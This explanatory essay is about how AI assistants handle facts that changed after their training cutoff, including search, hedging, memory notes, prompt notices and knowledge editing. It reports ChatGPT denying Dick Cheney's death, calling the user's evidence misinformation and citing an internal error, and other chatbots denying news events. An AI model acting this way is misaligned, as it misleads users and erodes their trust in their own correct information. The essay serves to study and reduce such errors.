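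Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, died on the evening of November 3, 2025, and news organizations reported it the next morning. On November 5, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked ChatGPT for the date of Cheney's death to check it for an article, and he published the exchange in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*. ChatGPT answered that Cheney had not died. When Abernathy objected, it wrote that viral posts and memes had claimed Cheney's death and that whatever he had seen was almost certainly satire, a misread obituary or misinformation.

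Abernathy then pasted a link to the *New York Times* report. ChatGPT replied that an internal error had kept it from opening the page and that there was no credible evidence of the death. It offered to check the major news outlets, which suggests that it had not yet done so. It accepted the death and gave the correct date only after a second link, to *Newsweek*. By then, Abernathy writes, he had begun to doubt his own sanity.

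ChatGPT's first answer was an ordinary outdated fact. Its later answers were worse because it treated its lack of information as evidence that the event hadn't happened and offered an explanation for the user's supposed mistake. It had done much the same to Tony Polanco's colleagues in 2023, when it defended its false report of his death by citing reports he knew nothing about.

A commenter told Abernathy he should have given ChatGPT the current date. The date might have made the model more cautious, but it would not have supplied the fact that Cheney had died.

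The question was also evidence, as in the Foreman example, but much stronger because it presupposed the death. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a man of 84 had a 10% chance of having died since the cutoff, and that people are 50 times as likely to ask when someone died if the person is really dead. The question then raises the probability that he is dead from 10% to about 85%, so a denial would probably be wrong. Confirming the death would also be premature if a false report of death does ten times as much harm as a false denial, because the probability would need to be about 91%. A model can instead follow Anthropic's rule against confirming or denying by writing that it has no record of Cheney's death, that its information ends in a certain month, and that current news reports are a better guide.

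Chatbots made the same mistake when a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists press reports that Perplexity, xAI's Grok and Google's AI gave false or contradictory accounts. Some answers denied the shooting, and some named the wrong suspect. The database's summaries are AI-generated and do not show how often the denials occurred. Perplexity and Grok can search the web, so outdated training data cannot be the whole explanation. Denials do the most harm while a story is breaking, because that is when people are trying to find out what happened.

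Training models to resist hoaxes may contribute to wrongful denials of recent events. Without search, a model cannot distinguish a true report of last week's death from an invented one, because its weights contain neither. A model that has learned to correct false premises will then correct both. Whether a model can judge such a claim depends on the date of the supposed event. If a user asks about Scholz's death in 2019, the model can reply that he was chancellor years later. If the supposed event falls after the effective cutoff, or so shortly before it that little text about it would exist, the model has no grounds for a correction.

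Accepting every claim would also be a mistake, because a user may be repeating a hoax or may want the model to write that a living person is dead. A model that neither confirms nor denies the claim is safe in both cases, and it can still decline to write an obituary until it has seen a source.

### How readers respond to hedges

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Accuracy seems to have improved because fewer people accepted wrong answers, though some still did. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

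Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimate how often it is right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

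Both experiments support hedging in general, but the second suggests that a long, fluent biography with one caveat at the end may leave the reader more confident than a short answer would. The caveat should therefore go next to the fact it concerns. The experiments dealt with doubt about whether an answer was right, whereas a hedge such as "as of January 2025" gives the date of the information. A reader may take the date as a sign of precision and trust the answer more, so a developer should not assume that a date alone will make people check. For that reason, the well-hedged answer about Scholz adds "someone else may well hold the office by now."

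One argument against hedging every answer is that it annoys users. OpenAI says its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Such feedback is weak evidence about accuracy, because users may not know when an answer they liked was wrong. But if an assistant irritates people with warnings, they will stop paying attention to the ones that matter.

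If a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help readers tell which answers are outdated. If 10 of 100 answers about people are outdated and all 100 carry the same hedge, each hedged answer has a 10% chance of being outdated. If the model instead hedges only 20 answers, including 8 of the outdated ones, the chance is 40% for a hedged answer and 2.5% for an unhedged one, so readers know which answers to check. The drawback is that the other two outdated answers carry no warning and will look more trustworthy than if every answer had one.

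How well this works depends on choosing the right 20 answers. Change rates and election dates can guide much of that choice, and a company with access to the weights could add something like the drift probe. A date of birth needs no hedge, but a four-year post has a 12% chance of a new holder after six months, which justifies a clause with the date. Harm matters as well as probability, so a model answering from memory should date every statement about a private person's criminal record, even if a few of those hedges turn out to be unnecessary.

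## Searching for the current fact and settling conflicts between sources

A model that can search the web can learn what happened after its cutoff, but only if it runs a search, finds the right pages and reads them correctly. The work has six steps:

1. Decide whether to search.
2. Write a query that can bring up a change.
3. Check that the results are about the right person.
4. Work out what date each source describes.
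5. Settle conflicts among the sources, and between them and the model's stored knowledge.
6. Give the date of the information in the answer.

### The Maduro case

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

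*Wired* called these answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On January 5, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. The story was easier to find by January 5, but it was world news within hours, so a search on January 3 would probably have found it too.

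Companies do not disclose how their products determine which questions need a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computation on the answer. Saving computation this way is awkward because questions about very surprising events look much like questions about hoaxes, and both need a search.

### How reliably models decide to search

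Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested how well models decide whether to search, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half covered general knowledge, and half covered facts from news articles of November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Both got 83% of the news questions right with search. Without it, GPT-5 mini got 37% right and Grok 4 Fast got 24%. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On most of the others, it chose "not enough information".

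GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched more often when a question contained a year or a word such as "recent", as about 58% of the news questions did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and penalizes not searching, they scored about 0.84 on those questions and about 0.57 on the others. "Who runs the hospital?" contains no such cue. It is also harder than a typical question in this test, which asked about events the models had never encountered. When a fact is outdated, the model already has a confident answer and no sign that it needs to search.

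Models don't always search when a question requires it. *Look It Up* (2025) tested models on questions that all required a search. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them and answered the rest from memory.

Products differ much more in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Instructions account for only part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3, which is more than three times as often as GPT-5.3 did. A developer who needs a search on a certain kind of question should therefore have the program run it rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt.

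More searching did not always help. Another model graded the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5. On the prompts where GPT-5.3 searched, it scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. That small drop means little, because the grader came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, but Claude's 825 searches brought no clear gain.

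### The "search first" instruction

Unofficial copies of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude apps contain a section called "search_first" that gives the model little choice about whether to search. In the copy on the page *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, the section requires a search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, including who holds a role and whether a law still applies. It states that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search" and tells the model to search at once instead of answering from memory and offering to check. Another unofficial comparison, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, lists the section as new in April 2026. Only one of the two prompts in the first comparison contains the section, so Anthropic may not use it with every model.

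According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, so nobody outside Anthropic can confirm their wording. The published rules about hedging and pointing people to web search therefore cover only how Claude handles questions about living people when search is off.

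If the copies are accurate, the instruction directly addresses the failure in the Maduro case, because it triggers a search based on the kind of question rather than the model's confidence, which stays high after a fact has changed. The instruction would also help explain why Claude made no errors in Search Engine World's test.

### When a search is worth its cost

Searching takes time and money, which is why products do not search on every question. A simple rule weighs that cost against the risk. Search if

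chance of change × harm > cost of a search

The change-rate formula gives the chance. A convenient unit for the harm is the burden of one search, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as doing one search. The right-hand side is then 1.

If a chief executive's post changes hands every four years on average and a model's information is six months old, the chance of a new chief executive is 12%. In a draft that only colleagues will read, someone will probably notice the wrong name, so the harm might be 2. The expected harm is then 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, and a search isn't worth it. In a press release the harm might be 100, which makes the expected harm 12, so the model should search.

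If there is a 12% chance that a fact has changed, searching is worthwhile when an error would be more than about 8 times as bad as the trouble of searching. If an error would be 100 times as bad, searching is worthwhile once the chance of change exceeds 1%, which happens about two weeks after the cutoff for a post with a four-year term. For anything that will be published, this means searching first in nearly every case.

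An estimate of the harm from an outdated fact should count only the harm that remains after a hedge. An internal draft can carry the note "chief executive as of June, please check", which reduces the harm further, but a press release can't.

### Agents that act on a fact

Someone who reads an answer on a screen may know that the director has left, or may never use the answer. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system, may act without anyone checking the statement first. In the harm formula from earlier, H = D × a × (1 − c), the chance a that someone acts on the statement then becomes 1, and the chance c of a correction beforehand drops to almost zero. Suppose the damage D is 100 and, for an ordinary answer, a is 0.2 and c is 0.5, which gives a harm of 10. If the agent sends the letter itself, the harm is about 100, so a search is justified even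 when the fact is one-tenth as likely to have changed.

Some of these errors are hard to undo. A bank may not be able to recall a payment to a former supplier's account, and a letter addressed to a dead man can't be taken back once his widow has read it. If an error is published on a web page, other assistants may find the page in their own searches and treat it as a source.

Agents also repeat the same action many times. If an agent writes to 500 men aged 76 using records that are eighteen months old, about 28 of them will have died, according to the life table. The chance that any one letter is addressed to a man who has died is only 5.7%, but the company should expect some complaints.

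In a long task, a fact can change between the check and the action. An agent may look up who a director is on Monday and send the contract on Friday. For a four-year post, the chance of a change in those four days is about 0.27%. That does not justify a second search for an ordinary letter, but it does for a payment with a harm of 1,000 (0.0027 × 1,000 = 2.7). *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use a tool do not match people's sense of how much time has passed. So the program should repeat the check just before any step that can't be reversed, whether or not the model calls the search tool.

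### Framing the query

Searching for the office works better than searching for the person the model remembers, because a query that names the person can contain the outdated fact. "Chancellor Olaf Scholz" brings up pages about Scholz as chancellor, while "German chancellor December 2026" doesn't assume who holds the office. When the question is about a person, a second query can look for a change, with words such as "successor", "resigned" or "obituary". A second query is in line with normal practice, since Amani and colleagues found that assistants in real conversations typically ran between two and four queries per searched prompt. Someone who has changed their name needs a search under both names.

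Models do not reliably put dates in their search queries. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) studied agents that search for legal information, where the right law depends on the date of the case. Agents without special training favored the law as it stood around their training cutoff. On the same questions, they wrote between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a date, while an agent trained on feedback about its answers wrote 502. Most developers cannot retrain a model, but they can instruct it to include the current month and year in its queries, or have the program add them.

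Where the model searches also affects its accuracy. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 115 questions about legal changes after the models' cutoffs. Models that searched a curated collection of statutes scored between 0.78 and 0.88, while models that searched the open web scored between 0.25 and 0.67. From memory, they scored as low as 0.08 on applying the right version of the law. For facts about people, the nearest equivalent to the curated collection is an official source, such as a parliament's list of members or a company register. A small organization's own website is less dependable because it may be out of date.

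### Identifying the right person

On July 18, 2025, the American humor columnist Dave Barry searched for his own name on Google and found an AI-written answer to "What happened to Dave Barry?" that gave his date of death as November 20, 2024. According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, the system had confused him with a political activist of the same name from Dorchester, Massachusetts, who died in 2016. The date was wrong for both men, and the answer also included the columnist's Pulitzer Prize and photograph. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* describes a series of further answers, all different and many inaccurate.

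Searching for a person's name and "died" can make a model more likely to confuse people who share a name, because the search will find anyone with that name who has died. If 20 people share a name and are equally likely to appear in the news, an article that gives only the name has a 5% chance of being about the right person.

Banks face the same problem when they check the news for crimes by their customers. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) lists the traditional clues: other people and organizations in the article, its dates and its subject. The paper's system uses a language model to judge whether the article matches the customer's identity. *ADAM* (2025), a system for answering questions about biographies, filters candidates by nationality and date of birth when it starts from a picture.

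A workable rule is to match at least one detail besides the name, such as a birth year, town or employer, before linking an article to a person, and at least two before reporting a death or a crime. The model should leave out any article that contradicts a known detail. If an article neither confirms nor contradicts any known detail, the model can mention that it may be about someone else, but omitting it is safer when the person is private and the claim is damaging.

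### Outdated pages in the results

Outdated pages are easy to find because they match the question as well as current ones do. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured this with a search engine that held both current and older versions of Wikipedia articles. Their questions covered facts that had changed between monthly snapshots from 2024. When the engine ranked pages by relevance alone, the first five results included an outdated page for 88% of the questions and a current page for 87%. Ranking older pages lower cut the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but also cut the share with a current page to 70%.

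They then gave the models fixed sets of passages. Each set had one current passage, two irrelevant passages and, in most conditions, one outdated passage. The models also received the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B: right | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
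| No outdated passage | 93% | 4% | 77% | 4% |
| Outdated passage added, most relevant first | 81% | 15% | 54% | 20% |
| Outdated passage added, newest first | 88% | 9% | 41% | 36% |
| Outdated passage added, oldest first | 74% | 20% | 62% | 13% |

In the remaining cases the models expressed uncertainty. Putting the newest passage first helped the large model but badly hurt the small one, so developers have to test the order on the model they use. When the only useful-looking passage was outdated, the models often gave the old fact with confidence. This was worse than giving them no useful passage, in which case they mostly said that they did not know.

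The older passages were earlier versions of the same article, nearly identical to the current one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the real web is not like this. An old newspaper profile, for example, at least looks different from a new one.

### When a document overrides correct memory

A search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 pieces of guidance that official sources had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They asked models about each one without a document, and when a model answered correctly, they added one outdated document and asked again.

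With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust it, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge. One outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model. Developers often tell a model to "answer only from the search results" to prevent invented facts, but these results suggest that the same instruction makes outdated facts more likely.

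For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers hardly changed. When the researchers added a sentence or a small table giving the date the old guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 cases with the sentence and in all 50 with the table. Smaller models improved less.

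None of the 317 reversals is about a person, but handovers of office have the same form. A model that finds a 2023 page describing Scholz as chancellor has to infer that he may have left office, unless it also sees a line such as "Scholz: December 8, 2021 to May 6, 2025". A program can take these end dates from Wikidata and put them next to the search results.

Ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates, the reduction was small, and wrong dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

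The opposite mistake, keeping an outdated memory despite a current document, seems to be less common. In the same study, models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, although a document is easy to follow when it agrees with what a model has stored. The broadcasters' study includes an example from a real product, Copilot, which named Francis as pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

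These results complicate the cost rule, which assumed that a search always helps. Let p be the chance that the fact has changed and H the harm of a wrong answer. Let s be the share of changed facts that a search corrects, and m the share of unchanged facts that a search makes wrong. Then

value of a search = H × [p × s − (1 − p) × m]

With illustrative values of s = 0.8, m = 0.03 and H = 100, a 12% chance of change gives a value of about 7 search costs, so the search is still well worth doing. At a 2% chance, the value is −1.3, and the search does more harm than good. For serious facts that seldom change, such as a criminal record, the developer still needs to search, but in a source with a much lower m, such as the court's own register.

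### Settling a conflict

Before choosing between two sources, a model should find out why they differ.

| Why the sources differ | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| They describe different times | A profile from 2024 names Scholz, a report from June 2025 names Merz | A page that reports the handover |
| A change is under way | The party has won the election, but the old chancellor is still in office | The date of taking office |
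| They are about different people | An obituary for another Dave Barry | A birth year, town or employer |
| One is wrong | A post reports a death, and the person's agent denies it | The source closest to the event |

A page that reports the change is the best evidence, because it also explains why older pages differ. A recent page that mentions a title in passing is weaker, since its writer may have copied an old biography. The model should not settle a conflict by counting pages. Pages with the old name will outnumber pages with the new one in the months after a handover, and ten websites that repeat one news agency's report amount to one source.

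When a document conflicts with a model's memory, the model can use its effective cutoff to decide which to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash's training text ends in January 2025, so an article from June 2025 should outweigh the model's memory of who holds an office, but a page from 2022 should not. An undated page should not outweigh it either, unless it describes a change the model has no record of, in which case the model should look for a dated report. For facts that can't change, such as a birthplace, only the reliability of the source matters.

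### Death hoaxes and the first hours after an event

False reports of celebrities' deaths circulate regularly on social media, and a search may return them. Searching does not protect assistants from other false claims either. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims spreading online, and multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its corrections.

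The more famous a person is, the more strongly a lack of death reports suggests that the person is alive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the life table gives a 5.7% chance that a former boxing champion has died, and that 99% of such deaths lead to an article a search would find. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.06%. For a retired school principal of the same age, perhaps only 30% of deaths lead to a page a search would find, so finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4%. A model can therefore treat a rumor of the champion's death as probably false if no news organization has confirmed it by the next day, but it cannot do the same for the principal.

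In the first hours after an event, a lack of reports is weaker evidence, and the available material is less reliable. Tuquero's (2026) *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* describes an X user's AI-generated picture of soldiers in fatigues leading Maduro away, which spread widely. In the authentic pictures, the agents escorting him wore no fatigues. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* also traced fakes from the same day. The capture was real, but a model that finds a fact check with "Maduro", "capture" and "AI-generated" in its title could easily conclude that it never happened.

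For a death or an arrest reported within the last day, the safest answer includes who is reporting it, when they reported it, and whether the family, an employer or the authorities have confirmed it. It should neither endorse the report nor call it a hoax. An agent that sends condolences or edits biography pages can wait a day, since acting on a false report of a death does far more harm than acting late on a true one.

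### Giving the date of what the search found

An answer should give the date of the source's information, which can be much older than the date of the search. "According to the hospital's website today" sounds current even if nobody has changed the page since 2023. A better answer about a director would be: "The most recent report that names her as director is from March 2025. I found no later report of a change." When a handover is clear, the name and start date are enough: "Friedrich Merz, since May 6, 2025."

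When a search finds nothing useful, a model should give the hedged answer it would have given without searching, but this is hard for models. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. The effect was strongest for questions that left out necessary context. "Is Anna Keller still teaching?" lacks that context if the user hasn't named a town or school, and the results will include several people with that name.

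### Stores of facts need revising

Many companies keep their own collection of documents or extracted facts instead of searching the web for each question, and old documents stay in the collection when new ones are added. After Queen Elizabeth II died, such a collection would contain both an article about King Charles III and an older sentence naming Elizabeth as Scotland's head of state. A question about Scotland's head of state might retrieve only the older sentence.

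Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE that revises the store whenever a document arrives. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the stored facts most similar to the new document.
2. A language model labels each of them as supported, unaffected or contradicted. For a contradicted fact, the system records the date on which it stopped being true, or rewrites it into a sentence that is true now.
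3. The model extracts the new facts from the document and adds them.

If the store contains "Mary works in a warehouse" and a document reports that the warehouse has fired her, ERASE marks the old sentence as false from that date. It keeps each fact's history, so it can still answer questions about where Mary used to work.

The researchers tested ERASE on 1,409 questions built from Wikidata facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024, with a news article for each fact, and on invented conversations in which people's jobs and friendships changed. ERASE raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points with one model and by 6 to 10 with another, compared with a store that only adds entries.

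ERASE did no better than the ordinary store when a change had unstated consequences. If Bob tells a friend that he has left Microsoft for Google, then Jane at Microsoft is no longer his coworker. ERASE looks for stored facts that resemble the new text, so it may miss the one about Jane. A company that keeps facts about people could list the dependent facts in advance. A death, for example, should trigger a review of the person's jobs, memberships and marriage, and of the sentence that names someone else as their husband or wife.

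### Notes in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, such as "user's boss is Anna Keller" or "visits father on Sundays". These notes contain facts about private people, which a web search can rarely correct.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier note outdated without mentioning it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, or a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made another request that mentioned neither fact. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when the request contained it. The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly, although the test included large models such as GPT-5.4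 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In ordinary use the error can be painful. A user might mention in March that they visit their father on Sundays, then ask in October for help with his eulogy. If the assistant suggests a Father's Day present the following June, it has failed to connect two messages in its own history.

Sometimes no later message corrects an outdated note. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) distinguishes notes that new information replaces from notes that expire with time alone. For example, "My sister is on maternity leave" will be false in two years even if the user never mentions her again.

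An assistant's simplest protection against outdated facts is to store less. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants' memory, excludes rapidly changing states and anything an assistant can easily look up with live tools. By that standard, an assistant should never store who the German chancellor is. The notes it does keep should be dated, written in the past tense ("in March, the user's boss was Anna Keller") and given a time limit, after which the assistant asks the user before relying on them. Answering "Is Anna Keller still your boss?" takes the user a second, and asking is usually the only way to check a fact about a private person.

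## Correcting a fact by prompt notices and knowledge editing

Search is useful for changes the developer has not heard about. A developer who already knows that a fact has changed can correct it more directly, by adding a notice with the new fact to the system prompt or by knowledge editing, which changes the model's weights. A notice takes a minute to write. Knowledge editing has been studied extensively but has mostly performed poorly in realistic tests.

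### Notices in the system prompt

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the system prompt of its apps stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president. Willison attributes the denial to the model's knowledge cutoff combined with its correct knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The model probably treated users who mentioned President Trump as if they were repeating that claim.

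The same could happen to a singer who dies after years of death hoaxes, so people like that are good candidates for a notice.

Anthropic removed the sentence in April with Claude Opus 4.7. Willison attributes this to the new model's reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026, which gives it a year of text about Trump's second term.

Sometimes a company needs a correction within days. Katie Paul reported in *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot’s confusion* that Meta's chatbot was still naming Joe Biden as president on January 23, 2025, three days after Trump's inauguration, and that Meta was treating the problem as urgent. Meta had known since November who would take office and when. For scheduled changes like this, a developer can write the prompt notice in advance and turn it on when the change happens.

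The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains a longer notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced in August. It concerns a company, but the same form could be used for a person. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access to both on June 12 because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The notice gives these dates, links to Anthropic's statement, and explains that the events came after the model's training cutoff. It instructs the model to confirm the events if asked and not to deny the suspension. Because the notice may itself become outdated, its last sentence instructs the model to look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site.

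A notice for a model whose training text ends in January 2025 could follow the same pattern:

> On May 6, 2025, the German parliament elected Friedrich Merz chancellor in place of Olaf Scholz. This happened after your training data ends. Confirm it if it comes up. This notice is dated June 1, 2025, and things may have changed since then, so search if you can.

Some evidence suggests that models follow such sentences. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a sentence with an end date corrected nearly all of the two large models' answers.

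### Where notices fall short

A notice works only in the product that contains it. Anthropic states that updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build on its models. A bank's assistant running on Opus 4.6 had no sentence about Trump in its prompt unless the bank wrote one.

The US government's chatbot, America.gov, is a product of this kind. It opened on September 29, 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and answers from about 29,000 government websites (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). That day, someone asked it whether a president had ever faced a criminal indictment, and its answer called the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump". The only report of this seems to be Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him*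 (2026), which relies on a screenshot that the liberal outlet MeidasTouch posted on X. The Associated Press story on the launch, which ABC News ran as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), does not mention it. That story quotes another answer from the same day, according to which Trump had won the 2016 and 2024 elections.

"Former President" was accurate when prosecutors indicted Trump in 2023, but it is unknown why the chatbot used the phrase in 2026. Its answers to other questions about Trump also changed during the first two days. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), experts said that nobody could determine the reason without knowing how the site is configured. America.gov may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so a developer who adds a notice to such a product should also clear the stored answers, or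 some users will keep receiving the old one.

Notices also do not scale to large numbers of facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, extracted 506,035 new or changed facts from Wikidata for five months of 2024. Written as questions and answers, these facts take up 6.9 million tokens, which no company would place before every conversation.

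A program can keep a list of notices and add one to the prompt only when the user's question contains a matching name or office. A 40-token notice included in a million conversations a day gives the model 40 million extra tokens to read. If only 100 of those conversations concern the person, adding the notice on a match reduces that to 4,000. The program should add the notice about Merz when a question mentions "Scholz", "Merz" or "German chancellor", because users will ask in all three ways. Notices about people with common names also need a second identifying detail.

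For private people, a matched notice is also better than a permanent one because users regularly extract and publish system prompts. A prompt that lists people whose convictions no longer stand would spread the information that those people want forgotten.

### Editing one fact, step by step

Knowledge editing requires access to the weights, so only a model's maker or someone with an open-weight copy can do it. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. For example, an engineer could try it on an open-weight model that still names Scholz as chancellor.

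The first step is to locate the fact. The engineer runs the model on "The chancellor of Germany is" and records the hidden state at every layer and token. The engineer then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Germany" and runs the model again, and it no longer answers "Scholz". The engineer repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one recorded hidden state. If this brings back "Scholz", that state must carry the fact. Meng and colleagues found such states mainly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, here "Germany".

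The second step is to compute the weight change. Each layer has a block in which a weight matrix W multiplies an input vector k, called the key, and produces an output vector v, called the value. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. When the model reads "Germany" in this sentence, the key is k*, and the value Wk* leads it towards "Scholz". The engineer searches for a different value, v*, that makes the model answer "Merz". The new matrix is

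W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it records which keys are common. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, which means the model now gets the new value for Germany. For any other key k, the output moves by the same difference, v* − Wk*, multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The factor s determines how much the edit changes the output for each prompt, including prompts about facts it should leave alone. In a simplified example, keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix and drops out, and k* = (1, 0). If a rewording of the question produces the key (0.9, 0.4), then s is 0.9 and the reworded question gets most of the change. If "The president of Germany is" produces the key (0.7, 0.7), then s is 0.7, and the edit pushes the president's name towards Merz as well. A key of (0, 1) gets no change at all.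 Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to separate facts. But the method still relies only on the similarity of keys, so it is hard to reach every wording of one fact without also changing neighboring facts.

The third step is to test the edit with questions it should change and questions it should leave alone.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
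|---|---|---|
| the edit itself | The chancellor of Germany is | Friedrich Merz |
| rewording | Who heads the German government? | Friedrich Merz |
| a knock-on fact | Who is the German chancellor's spouse? | Charlotte Merz, no longer Britta Ernst |
| the reverse direction | What office does Olaf Scholz hold? | none that includes being chancellor |
| history | Who was German chancellor in 2023? | Olaf Scholz |
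| a neighboring fact | Who is the president of Germany? | Frank-Walter Steinmeier |

ROME's design handles the reverse question poorly. The edit is tied to the key for "Germany", but "What office does Olaf Scholz hold?" starts from the key for "Scholz", which the edit doesn't change. A full correction therefore needs at least one more edit for Scholz and one for Merz. An edit that is too strong can also apply too broadly, so that the model names Merz as chancellor in 2023 too.

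### From one edit to thousands

Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which makes many edits at once. It gives up the demand that each edit hold exactly and looks for the W′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ ‖W′kⱼ − Wkⱼ‖² + Σᵢ ‖W′kᵢ* − vᵢ*‖²

The first part adds up how far the outputs for ordinary text move, and the second adds up how far each edited fact still is from its target. The result is a compromise, so if two edited people have similar keys, neither gets exactly the value meant for them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers so that none has to change much.

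*AlphaEdit* (2024) prioritizes protecting old facts. It finds the directions that the keys of ordinary text hardly use, called the null space, and builds a matrix P that removes everything else from a vector. The new weights are W′ = W + ΔP. For an ordinary key k, Pk is close to zero, so W′k is almost the same as Wk whatever Δ is. However, an edit can take effect only through the part of its key k* that lies in the null space. If Pk* were exactly zero, no choice of Δ would change the answer. The protection also depends on the text sample used to find the null space, and a little-known person may hardly appear in it.

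Newer methods mostly handle edits that arrive one after another for as long as the model is in use. *LOKI* (Layer-Adaptive Orthogonal Knowledge Insertion, 2026) is another null-space method. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, observe that existing methods often fit the model to the exact prompt used for the edit. Their method, GLIME, adds training on which of several answers is preferable, so that the model learns to use the new fact in its own sentences. It also rehearses earlier edits while making new ones. They report much better results on reworded questions, with no loss in the model's general abilities.

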